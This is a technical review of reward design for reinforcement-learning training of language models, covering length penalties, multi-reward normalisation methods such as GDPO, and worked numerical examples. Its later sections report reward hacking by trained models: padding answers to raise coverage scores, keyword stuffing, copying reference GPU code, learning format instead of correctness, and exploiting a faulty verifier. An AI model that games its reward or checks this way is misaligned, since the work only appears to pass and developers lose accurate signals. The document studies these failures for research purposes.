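Lee and colleagues adjust the weight on brevity continuously, raising it by 2% at a time and lowering it by 5% whenever accuracy has dropped by more than two points. Their method measures length against 85% of the recent average for correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. On MATH-500, the model used 62% fewer tokens after training and its accuracy barely changed (88.4%, against 88.8% before), but on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These figures come from a single training run,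 which is weak evidence that the method is stable, given that two runs of a simpler design ended so differently.

In *CARE*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) train models that reason about videos with a reward that multiplies correctness by a length factor. This factor increases with length while the model is weak and decreases with length once the model is competent. The reward shifts from one to the other in four stages, according to a slowly changing average of the model's success rate. They report better accuracy and fewer tokens, with reasoning length rising and then falling during training.

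Li, Ma and colleagues, in *LEASH*, say that fixed penalties are hard to tune, and treat length control as a constrained optimization problem instead. In such methods, the designer sets a length limit and the program adjusts the penalty weight, raising it while responses exceed the limit and lowering it when they don't. The designer can then choose a limit they can reason about instead of a weight with no obvious meaning, such as 0.0003 points per token.

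### A ceiling for reasoning, a range for answers

Except for L1's exact target and *CARE*'s early stages, none of these designs penalizes a correct response for being too short. This makes sense for a reasoning trace, because a correct answer after 50 tokens is as good as one after 500, and the correctness check already sets a lower bound on length. If the model cuts a step it needed, it gets the answer wrong and loses the reward. The bound is weaker when the model can pass the check by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that doesn't reason at all is still right a quarter of the time.

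A correct answer can still leave out what the reader needs. In the example of the bicycle on the pavement, suppose a check gives a reward of 1 for naming the obstacle and its side, and the model produces "Careful.", "Bicycle right.", the seven-word reminder and the forty-word description. Their average length is 12.5 words. Under GR3, with α at 0.33 and words in place of tokens, their rewards are 0, 0.95, 0.84 and 0.49, respectively. Because GR3 multiplies the check's reward by a length factor, "Careful." gets nothing for being short, whereas it would have gained from its brevity under a plain additive penalty. But "Bicycle right." now scores higher than the full reminder, even though the woman might take "right" as the direction to step.

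A simple way to protect the longer reminder is to pay full marks within a range and less on either side of it, for instance with the multiplier

S = min(1, ℓ / ℓ_low, ℓ_high / ℓ)

With a range of 6 to 12 words, the two-word reminder keeps a third of its reward, the seven-word reminder keeps all of it, and the forty-word description keeps 30%. WalkVLM-LR's squared term also penalises reminders that are too short or too long, but it has a single ideal length, so even a perfect reminder loses reward if the scene needs fewer words than usual.

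The task reward can also supply the lower bound. GR3 has no minimum length, yet its chat models did not become terse, presumably because the reward model gave lower scores to responses that left things out. This protects only against omissions that lower the reward model's score. When a response has a reasoning trace and a separate answer, the reward can set a ceiling on the trace's length and a range for the answer's, provided the program counts the two parts separately. Kimi's formula does not count them separately.

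## What happens when several rewards are added together?

Most of the length rewards described so far are added to only one other reward, a correctness check. WalkVLM-LR combines four rewards, and some systems use as many as seven. GRPO needs a single advantage for each response, so systems usually add the rewards first and then normalise the totals within the group, as they would a single reward.

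When several rewards are added together, the one that varies most within a group of responses largely determines which responses training reinforces, whatever the designers intended. Groups of responses that earned quite different rewards can also get identical advantages.

### The most variable reward decides the ranking

Suppose a policy writes four reminders of 20, 22, 40 and 60 words for the same street scene, and WalkVLM-LR's length and fluency rewards score them. The length reward has an ideal of 20 words and a maximum of 1, while the fluency reward is a few hundredths of a point, as it usually would be. Suppose also that the 20-word reminder is badly worded and the 22-word one reads best.

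| Reminder | Length reward | Fluency reward | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantage from separate terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.64 | −0.55 |
| 22 words | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 1.73 |
| 40 words | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | −0.22 |
| 60 words | −3.00 | 0.08 | −2.92 | −1.45 | −0.95 |

When the program normalises the totals, the badly worded reminder gets almost as much reinforcement as the best one. All four advantages are within 0.03 of what the length reward alone would have produced. The standard deviation is 1.89 for the length rewards and 0.035 for the fluency rewards, so length counts 54 times as much as fluency.

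For the last column, the program normalises each reward before adding them. Length contributes 0.66, 0.66, 0.13 and −1.45, and fluency contributes −1.21, 1.07, −0.36 and 0.50. The 22-word reminder is now clearly the best, and the badly worded one falls below the 40-word one. A walker might not agree with that ranking, but fluency at least has some influence.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalising the total reward is the same as normalising each reward separately, weighting each by its standard deviation divided by the total's, and then adding them. For the four reminders, these weights are 1.005 for length and 0.019 for fluency.

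A designer could multiply the fluency reward by 54 to balance the two rewards, but this would work only for this group. If training later brings every reminder to between 19 and 21 words, the length rewards will differ by at most 0.0025, and differences in the enlarged fluency reward will far outweigh that.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage when the program normalises the total. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. In the example above, the correlation for fluency is −0.27, so the more fluent reminders tended to get slightly lower advantages.

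The effect appeared when a small Llama model was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for translation quality and another for readability. When GRPO was applied to the sum of the two rewards, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while translation quality fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped using Japanese and paraphrased the English text in simpler English. An AI judge preferred its output to the untrained model's in only 36% of comparisons. When the two rewards were normalised separately, the judge preferred the trained model's output in 69% of comparisons, and both rewards rose slightly.

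### Different rewards, same advantage

*GDPO* illustrates the second problem with two responses and two rewards. Each reward is either 0 or 1, so a response's total reward can be 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two responses | Advantages from the total | Advantages from separate terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

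With only two responses, the standard deviation of the totals is proportional to the gap between them, so dividing by it removes the effect of the gap's size. Liu and colleagues argue that when one response earns neither reward, the other should be reinforced more for earning both rewards than for earning one. Normalising the rewards separately achieves this because each reward contributes its own 0.71. It still doesn't distinguish the first row from the last, because a reward that both responses earn contributes nothing.

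In larger groups, normalising the total keeps the differences between responses' advantages proportional to the differences between their totals. Normalising each reward separately before adding them mainly makes rare rewards count more. Suppose one of four responses earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and one earns neither. Their totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which give advantages of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and −1.50. Separate normalisation gives 0.63, 0.37, 0.37 and −1.37, so the response with the rarer reward gets the highest advantage.

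Normalising each reward separately gives zero advantages in Liu and colleagues' example with three responses, although they say the advantages would be non-zero. Two responses earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. The first reward contributes 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second contributes −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so the two terms cancel exactly.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, also separates the second row of the table from the others. Liu and colleagues tried this on a task where a small Qwen model had to call software tools in a fixed format. The model learned to make the calls about as well as with GRPO, but none of its test responses were in the correct format, compared with 76% with GRPO.

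### How GDPO works

GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. Liu and colleagues published it in January 2026, and Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed its first step, followed by an unweighted sum, a few months earlier. It replaces GRPO's calculation of the advantage with three steps:

1. For each reward, the program subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation.
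2. It multiplies each normalised reward by a weight and adds the results for each response.
3. It normalises these sums again, this time across all the prompts in the batch.

The sums in each group average zero, so the third step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. This keeps the updates from growing as designers add rewards. Four unrelated rewards, for example, would otherwise produce advantages about twice as large as one reward. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, training sometimes failed to converge. The rest of the update is the same as in GRPO.

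On the tool-calling task, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model made correct calls 32.8% of the time when trained with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its responses correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. These figures are averages over five training runs.

### A limit of 4,000 tokens

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can keep its accuracy while obeying a length limit. They trained three reasoning models for 500 steps on competition mathematics problems, sampling 16 responses to each problem. One reward gave 1 point for a correct answer, and the other gave 1 point for any response of up to 4,000 tokens, whether or not it was correct.

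With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, nearly every response met the length limit within about 100 steps under both methods, but correctness fell as this happened. Correctness then recovered, and rose higher with GDPO than with GRPO. After about 400 steps, it kept improving with GDPO but began to fall again with GRPO, and the longest responses in each GRPO batch grew sharply. On AIME 2024, the model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO.

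The table shows results for a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B. In the last two rows, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only when the answer was correct.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | AMC accuracy | AMC responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 82.9% | 57.2% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 0.6% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 0.3% |
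| GRPO, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 82.9% | 8.6% |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 85.9% | 3.8% |

In the second and third rows, GDPO scored 2.9 points higher than GRPO on AIME, averaged over 16 attempts. That is slightly less than one of the test's 30 problems. On the other four mathematics tests, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other. The evidence for GDPO is stronger with the smaller model, where it was more accurate than GRPO on all five tests, and with the gated length reward.

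Liu and colleagues also tried to protect accuracy by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 points, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently raise it. The model clearly exceeded the limit more often only at 0.25.

Gating the length reward, so that the model received it only when its answer was correct, changed the model's behaviour much more than halving the reward's weight did. With GDPO and the gated reward, the model was more accurate on AIME than before training, but 12.3% of its responses exceeded the length limit, compared with 0.2% with the ungated reward. Some of the extra accuracy probably came from these longer responses. With GRPO, even more responses exceeded the limit, and accuracy benefited less. Lowering the weight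 of the gated reward steadily increased the share of long responses, as expected.

A separate experiment on programming problems added a third reward, for code that runs without errors. Models trained with GDPO and GRPO then passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO models produced fewer errors and fewer responses over the length limit on all four sets of problems. On the hardest set, adding the third reward under GDPO lowered the share of programs with errors from 36.2% to 28.0%, but it also lowered the share of tests passed from 48.4% to 45.1%.

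### Why models learn the easy reward first

A reward affects training only in groups where some responses earn it and others don't, so on hard problems a length reward can affect training in many more groups than a correctness reward. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, only 28% of groups of 16 responses contain a correct answer. If 15% of its responses meet the length limit, 93% of groups contain both responses that meet it and responses that don't.

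The model can also learn to be brief more easily than it can learn to solve more problems. It can shorten its responses on every problem by making the same few common tokens more or less likely, such as the one that ends the response. Solving more problems requires better reasoning, which may differ from one problem to the next.

Lowering the weight on length doesn't change either of these facts. Wherever the model can cut tokens without making more mistakes, any positive weight rewards the cut. And when all the answers in a group are wrong, GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *LightningRL*, where they rewarded a model for both correctness and speed. In groups with no correct response, the advantages depended only on speed, so they discarded those groups. They also normalised the two rewards separately, which made training steadier.

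Once nearly every response meets the limit, the length reward stops varying and most of the remaining signal comes from correctness. This fits the recovery in correctness after the first 100 steps. Lu, Wang and colleagues also found that some rewards level off early, and they consider it wasteful to keep the same weight on them (*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, 2025).

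Their results with fixed weights suggest that weights matter less than one might expect. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With accuracy weighted twice as heavily as conciseness, the model reached 83.2% accuracy with 701 tokens per response, averaged over the best checkpoints of each run. With accuracy given two thirds the weight of conciseness, it reached 83.7% with 650 tokens. With two other training algorithms, the same change in weights shortened responses by 17% and 19%, again with little effect on accuracy.

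### When a reward hardly varies

Separate normalisation gives every reward the same spread, even when the responses barely differ on it. Suppose that half of 16 responses to a problem are correct, and that one of the correct responses is the only one over the token limit. That response and each short wrong answer have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of −0.85. With separate normalisation, the long correct answer loses 3.75 for its length, because it is the only one over the limit. Its advantage before the batch step is −2.78, while each short wrong answer gets −0.72. Training then discourages the long correct answer more strongly than any of the wrong ones.

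Meaningless differences in fluency can grow just as the 0.01-point bonus for brevity did under GRPO. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with a single reward, the minimum noise in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, but a constant such as 0.000001 only prevents division by zero.

In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) found a case where GDPO failed badly. They trained two base models with the same kind of correctness reward and the same 4,000-token limit, giving both rewards equal weight. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

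| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| Normalised total | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Separate terms, no batch step | 38.8% | 45.4% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% |

GDPO left both models less accurate than before training, although almost all their responses met the length limit. More than 90% of the untrained models' responses already met it, so the length reward must have varied little from the start. That can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because separate normalisation without the batch step did about as well as normalising the total. On a tool-calling task with a 7-billion-parameter model, the batch step seemed to help instead. GDPO scored 60.1%, compared with 58.4% for the normalised total and 44.3% for separate normalisation without the batch step.

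Jiang and colleagues' method, DVAO, gives more weight to rewards that vary more within the group. This restores the ranking from the plain total, with smaller advantages. The four reminders get advantages of 0.63, 0.66, 0.12 and −1.42, so length dominates again. The method suits rewards that are all either 0 or 1, as in these experiments, because a small spread then means few responses differ. It doesn't help when one formula produces bigger numbers than another.

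Other comparisons are also mixed. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of a coding model with seven rewards. Averaged across four benchmarks, GRPO and GDPO scored within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO scored 1.6 points higher at the largest. *What Broke & Why* lists GDPO among the ideas that failed in its author's small-budget runs, and recommends gating secondary rewards on correctness. The case against adding raw rewards of very different sizes is solid, but it is much less clear that GDPO is the best replacement when the rewards already share a scale.

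### Compromises that no weights can reach

Even when separate normalisation works well, someone still has to choose the weights. Choosing equal weights means counting one standard deviation of fluency as much as one standard deviation of length.

Some good compromises also lose under every possible set of weights. Suppose that three policies score as follows for informativeness and brevity, on scales from 0 to 1:

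| Policy | Informativeness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Long reminders | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium reminders | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Terse reminders | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If the two weights add up to 1, the medium policy's weighted sum is always 0.4, while at least one of the other two policies scores 0.5 or more, so training on the weighted sum never favours the medium policy. All three policies are on the Pareto front, meaning that none is worse than another on both scores. Maximising a weighted sum can find only policies where the front bulges outwards, and the medium policy is where it curves inwards. Lu and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for changing the weights during training.

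A constraint can select the medium policy. If the designer requires a brevity of at least 0.3 and then maximises informativeness, the long policy is ruled out and the medium one beats the terse one. *SURF* (2026) lists this approach, called the ε-constraint method, among the established alternatives to a weighted sum. Another is Tchebycheff scalarisation, in which the designer ranks the policies by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With equal weights and an ideal of 1 on both scores, the medium policy wins because its largest unweighted shortfall is 0.6, compared with 1 for each of the others.

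A policy that chose between long and terse reminders at random, with equal probability, would average 0.5 on both scores and beat the medium policy. But each reminder would still give the walker too much or too little information.

Girgis and colleagues add constraints to GRPO. The designer sets the maximum share of responses that may break each rule, such as 5% of reminders exceeding 12 words. The program then adjusts the penalty weights during training, as *LEASH* does. If the program normalised the total, changing one weight would alter the standard deviation and therefore the influence of every other reward. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each term separately, which made learning more stable in a simple grid world with two safety rules.

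At any moment, this method still trains on a weighted sum, so it may alternate between long and terse reminders and meet the limit only on average, without ever settling on the medium ones.

### Adjusting weights in a working system

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues described the image-editing assistant for Alibaba's Qwen App, which is trained with five rewards. The model writes a list of about six suggested edits, and the rewards score the list for predicted clicks, valid format, fluency, length and diversity. The training program samples eight lists for each image, normalises each reward separately, adds the results with weights, and normalises the sum again across the batch.

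Three of the weights stay fixed. The other two, for length and diversity, change after every batch according to

new weight = old weight + κ · gap

The gap is positive when recent lists miss the target for that reward and negative when they meet it, and κ sets how fast the weight changes. The designers therefore choose a target, such as the share of lists that may contain near-duplicates, and the program finds the weight, keeping it between zero and a fixed cap. Zhang and colleagues added the cap because too much pressure for diversity can make the model invent unrelated objects to make its suggestions differ.

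Separate normalisation and moving weights together cut redundancy within the lists from 19.1% to 11.9%, and the experts rated the suggestions higher. Zhang and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, so either could account for most of the gain.

Suggestions that did not fit the image, such as removing a hat that nobody was wearing, made up 3.7% of the total after training with all five rewards, more than before reinforcement learning. None of the five directly measured whether an edit was possible, so changing their weights was unlikely to solve this. The rate fell below its starting level only when Zhang and colleagues added the sixth reward, for consistency with the image.

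## How do models score well without writing well?

A model can earn a high reward with a poor response whenever the reward formula doesn't fully measure what a reader needs. Researchers have seen some of these exploits in trained models. Others can be predicted from a reward formula, but nobody seems to have reported them yet.

### A 20-character summary

The smallest example has only one reward. Mukherjee, in *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters, using Hugging Face's example code almost unchanged. For a response of ℓ characters, the reward was

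R = −|20 − ℓ|

The highest possible reward is 0. "Lost job, need help." earns it, but so does the letter x typed 20 times.

The model found neither. It began filling every response with random numbers until it reached the software's limit of 256 tokens. Mukherjee gives the length as 256 characters, which earns −236. An ordinary summary of 120 characters would have earned −100, so the model was stuck at a poor reward and had not found a trick for earning a good one.

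One likely reason is that the limit is measured in tokens and the reward in characters. In English prose, 256 tokens are roughly 1,000 characters, but Qwen's tokenizer gives every digit its own token. If a response would have reached the limit anyway, switching from words to digits would have raised its reward from about −1,000 to −236.

Once all eight responses in each group had the same length, every advantage was zero. This happened less than 1% of the way through the dataset, and the reward stayed flat from then on. The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, had been too weak to prevent the collapse, but it was now the only term left to optimise. The divergence from the original model had risen sharply and now fell to about 0.05, but the summaries did not return. The penalty averages over tokens, and after a few random digits the original model would probably also predict more digits,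 so this kind of nonsense can have a low divergence.

Mukherjee suggests remedies including a larger model, a lower token limit, a stronger KL penalty and a judge that penalises incoherent text. WalkVLM-LR's Simplicity Reward can also reward incoherent text, because it gives full marks to any text of the ideal length. WalkVLM-LR relies on its other three rewards to rule out nonsense.

### Padding to cover more points

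A coverage reward counts how many of the wanted points a response contains. Extra text can raise this score but never lower it, so models can pad their responses without penalty, and several groups have observed such padding.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions. Each question came with a checklist, and the reward was the weighted share of checklist items that the response satisfied. The researchers also measured precision, the share of sentences that were necessary and correct, and had GPT-5.4 compare each trained model's responses with the untrained model's.

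| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Average length | Wins against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two extra items against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Coverage and precision (FORK) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

When the reward measured only coverage, responses became almost four times as long, and the judge nearly always preferred the untrained model. Adding two checks for padding to the grader's long checklist hardly helped, probably because two items change the total score very little.

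Ryu and colleagues' method, FORK, uses the harmonic mean of coverage and precision. To decide which sentences are necessary, a grading model gives each checklist item one point of credit and splits it among the sentences that address the item. If four sentences tell the patient to drink water, each gets a quarter of a point. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. When the researchers replaced the harmonic mean with a simple average, precision rose slightly to 55.3% but coverage fell to 26.2%, because the model could make up for missing content by being more precise.

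The same thing happens when models call software tools. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model answering chemistry questions received a reward for making the right calls and no penalty for extra ones. It made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and half were repeats. In 97% of cases it used up its allowance of calls without answering. With a precision term in the reward, it made about three calls and always finished.

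Precision also has gaps, because a true sentence counts as correct even if it repeats an earlier one or has little to do with the question. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to critique responses and rewarded for matching human critiques. The model wrote too many critiques when the reward measured coverage, and eventually wrote the same critique over and over when the reward combined coverage and precision. Splitting the credit, as FORK does, would discourage this repetition, but the developers instead told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

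In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model raised its scores for precision and detail by adding general facts that were true but less relevant. It won only 36.9% of comparisons with the untrained model. Adding a reward for relevance raised its win rate to 54.4%, and its responses still contained 23% more detail than the untrained model's.

### Keywords, copies and unfinished sentences

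WalkVLM-LR's Keywords Reward permits keyword stuffing if "frequency" means a count. Suppose the model repeats "bicycle right left" until it reaches 20 words. With the settings from the earlier worked example, this scores 1.00 for length, 6.67 for keywords and 0.10 for word-by-word accuracy. These add up to 7.77 even without the similarity and fluency scores, while the correct seven-word reminder scores 3.36 in total. If "frequency" means a share of all words, repetition gains nothing, but "Bicycle right left" scores 0.33 for keywords and the full reminder only 0.14. The model would then do best by dropping every word that isn't a keyword.

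Li and colleagues do not report either behaviour, and WalkVLM-LR's higher ROUGE scores suggest that its reminders remained ordinary sentences. However, a similar reward did produce stuffing in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), where a model names the emotions a person shows in a video. The scoring program ignored redundant synonyms, so extra emotion words carried no penalty. Each one was another chance to match the reference answer, and the model began listing many of them.

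The developers responded with three possible length penalties. All three apply only when an answer is longer than the reference, and they reduce its reward at different rates. If the reference has 10 words and the answer has 20, the strictest multiplies the reward by 1/11, or 0.09. The second multiplies it by 10/20, or 0.5, and the mildest, which uses logarithms, by 0.77.

A model can score well by copying when its reward compares the response with text in its input. Upadhyay and colleagues' content reward for style transfer is highest when the model returns the sentence unchanged, and only the style reward discourages this. They did not report copying as a problem, so the evidence for this exploit in prose is mostly the reward formula. WalkVLM-LR can't copy its annotations because they aren't in its input.

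The nearest observed case involves code. In *Kevin* (2025), models had to write faster versions of GPU programs, but smaller models often called or copied the reference program instead. When the task is too hard, a copy may be the only response in its group to get any reward, and GRPO then reinforces it strongly. The developers switched to a more capable model and gave zero reward to any response that used functions from the original library.

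A response can also stop mid-sentence and still earn a length reward, because a word count doesn't depend on whether the last sentence is finished. Laban and colleagues saw this in their news summaries and had to subtract points for unfinished sentences.

### Conflicting rewards for image captions

A good caption is correct, complete and easy to read, and rewarding one of these qualities can damage the others. To train CapRL-3B, a captioning model from 2025, its developers gave each caption to a language model that could not see the image and asked it questions about what the image showed. The reward was the share of questions that model answered correctly, so every extra detail in the caption could raise the reward.

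In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) compared it with a model they trained at Apple on a more balanced set of rewards. Both started from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. CaptionQA tests how well a caption supports question answering, DCScore measures correctness and completeness, and CapArena has a judge choose between captions from different models.

| Model | CaptionQA | DCScore | CapArena | Average length |
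|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.0 | 43.3 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL-3B | 82.6 | 48.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| BalCapRL-3B | 75.0 | 50.8 | −3.8 | 175 |

CapRL-3B improved most on the test closest to its training reward. Its captions became three times as long, and the judge rated them below the untrained model's. Its description of a carved pumpkin has ten numbered headings and mentions hair made of paper and a piece of cardboard with the number 4 on it, neither of which appears in a human description of the same photograph. The caption breaks off at "This detailed description should".

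BalCapRL has three rewards. To calculate the first two, a language model splits the caption into single factual claims.

- **Precision** is the share of claims that are true and that a person could point to in the image. "A red door" can pass, but "adds depth" cannot.
- **Coverage** is the share of claims in a reference caption, written by GPT-5-mini, that the new caption also makes or implies.
- **Language** is a model's average rating for clarity, fluency and coherence.

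Length affects only the language reward. A caption keeps this reward if it is between half and twice as long as the reference, and otherwise loses all of it. With a 200-word reference, length makes no difference to the reward between 100 and 400 words. Ye and colleagues chose a wide range because penalising every deviation might push captions to the reference length before the model had explored other lengths. They normalise each reward separately, as in GDPO.

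BalCapRL-3B improved on all three tests, although CapRL-3B remained well ahead on CaptionQA. A 7-billion-parameter version also improved on all three, rising from 74.9 to 79.1 on CaptionQA and from 13.7 to 28.5 on CapArena. DCScore checks individual claims much as the rewards do, so the CapArena result is more independent evidence.

To find out what each part contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time from a version with equal weights.

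| Version | CaptionQA | DCScore | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 75.0 | 52.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No precision reward | 73.6 | 41.2 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No coverage reward | 74.9 | 51.8 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No language reward | 76.3 | 53.4 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No requirement that claims be pointable | 63.5 | 39.2 | −85.7 | 240 |
| No length gate | 71.6 | 39.0 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Gate with an upper limit only | 71.4 | 39.4 | −31.0 | 80 |

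Without the gate, captions became shorter than before training. Ye and colleagues think the model was avoiding mistakes by saying less. The precision formula allows this, because a caption containing only three true claims has perfect precision. Requiring captions to be at least half the reference length prevented the shortening, which an upper limit could not have done.

Removing the language reward had the opposite effect and produced a model much like CapRL-3B, with long captions that did well on the first two tests and badly in the arena. But this also removed the length limits, which the gate enforces by withholding the language reward. Captions shrank when the researchers removed only the gate, which suggests that the language reward itself favours short captions while the coverage reward favours long ones.

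The arena scores are also fairly noisy. The full version scores −19.0 in a second comparison instead of −12.0, so the small drop without the coverage reward may be noise. The drop from loosening the gate is less likely to be noise. When captions could be up to three times the reference length, their length averaged 313, and the arena score fell to −62.7 even though DCScore rose to 54.0.

The lowest arena score went to the model trained without the requirement that its claims refer to something one can point to in the image. When shown three stone blocks against a red background, it wrote that the image "evokes a sense of calm and tranquility" and praised the arrangement as deliberate and thoughtful. These sentences are fluent and hard to call false, but they would fit many other photographs equally well.

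A perplexity reward permits bland text of this kind even more directly, because stock phrases are easy to predict. Suppose "Please be careful and watch your step" has a perplexity of 4 and a specific warning about a bicycle has a perplexity of 40. If neither contains repetition, WalkVLM-LR's Fluency Reward gives the stock phrase 0.20 and the specific warning 0.02. Li and colleagues do not report that their model became bland, and the model's accuracy and keyword rewards would count against such a phrase.

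### When length rewards backfire

Length rewards can also change the length of responses in ways their designers did not intend. In September 2026, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, published experiments with two very simple rewards for reasoning models:

short reward: R = y − L / L_max

long reward: R = y + L / L_max

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the reasoning, and L_max is the limit of 6,144 tokens. They used each reward to train Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics problems.

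Under the short reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses gradually shrank, then collapsed after about 35 steps, much like those of the other models trained with a penalty on every answer. The 4-billion-parameter model's responses also shrank at first, but their average length later rose. Correct responses were still getting shorter, so the increase came from wrong ones, and a growing share of responses never reached a final answer. The 8-billion-parameter model's responses stayed short, with only a slight rebound.

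According to He and colleagues, the short reward encourages brevity in both right and wrong answers and does not protect the steps that lead to a solution. They conjecture that further training damages the model's ability to complete a solution, and that it then produces incoherent text on more and more problems. This would be a breakdown in training rather than an exploit, because a long wrong answer earns the formula's lowest reward.

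The long reward lengthened responses as intended, but the extra text was of little use. Reasoning quickly grew towards the limit, and the share of responses that reached an answer fell to about 35% for the smallest model and 40% for the largest. Among the responses that reached an answer, accuracy hardly changed. A response that runs to the limit without answering still earns 1.00 under this formula, almost as much as the 1.10 for a correct answer in 600 tokens.

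Much of the added reasoning was repetition. One model, asked for the ratio of a room's length to its perimeter, calculated that the perimeter was 60 feet, wrote "Wait", and repeated the calculation. The share of sentences containing words that often introduce such loops rose as responses got longer. The researchers had picked these words by reading responses from the unstable part of training, so they were more likely to find an increase there. However, the examples and the falling answer rate also suggest that repetition increased.

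They also propose a method called CARE, which is unrelated to the video method of the same name. For each problem, it compares the accuracy of the shorter half of the sampled responses with that of the longer half. It applies the short reward if the shorter half is more accurate and the long reward if the longer half is. If the halves are equally accurate, as when all the responses are right or all are wrong, it applies neither. With CARE, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% with 6,907 tokens over four mathematics tests, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 tokens after training on correctness alone.

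### Learning the format and losing the answer

A format reward can do damage even when nobody is trying to control length. In a small 2026 test, a researcher trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 school arithmetic problems, rewarding it only for putting its final answer inside a pair of tags, whether or not the answer was right.

The share of responses in the correct format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the fall in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, when it dropped to 0.060. The model could solve some of these problems before training, but the reward did not favor correct answers.

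Rewarding only accuracy had the opposite side effect, lowering correct formatting from 0.390 to 0.062. A combined reward, weighted 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, improved both, raising accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325 and correct formatting from 0.390 to 0.838. These are single runs of a very small model, so they show that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

Adding a correctness reward does not always stop a model from improving only its format. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) trained a medical search system with a small format reward added to the reward for correct answers. The format score rose steadily, while the correctness score fluctuated without improving. When only correct answers could earn the format reward, both scores rose. Correct answers are probably rarer in long medical searches than in school arithmetic, which would give the format reward more influence.

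### Signs to watch for

A developer who plots only the total reward could easily miss this problem. In the first *QuarkMedSearch* run, the rising format score would have raised the total even though the answers were no better. Plotting each reward separately makes the problem visible. If one reward rises while another stalls or falls, the developer should read some responses before training further.

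The average length can be just as misleading. If half of a model's reminders have 5 words and half have 35, the average is 20, but no reminder is close to the target. In Mukherjee's run, the clearest warning was that the spread of rewards within each group fell to zero. For He and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, the clearest warning was the widening gap between the lengths of correct and incorrect responses. The share of responses that hit the token limit or never reach an answer is also worth tracking.

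Developers should measure the length of a model's output before truncating it. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service. The rewriting model learned to add clauses mentioning several things the user might have meant, because the scoring model slightly favoured overlapping words. Each query was cut to a fixed maximum length before scoring, so text past that point did not affect the reward. More and more queries reached the maximum, but the reward looked the same as it would have for a model without this problem.

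Even with all these plots, a developer needs at least one measure that isn't used in training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, GRPO raised the share of responses that a faulty checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same happened in all five repetitions, and each would have looked like a success judging by the checker's acceptance rate.

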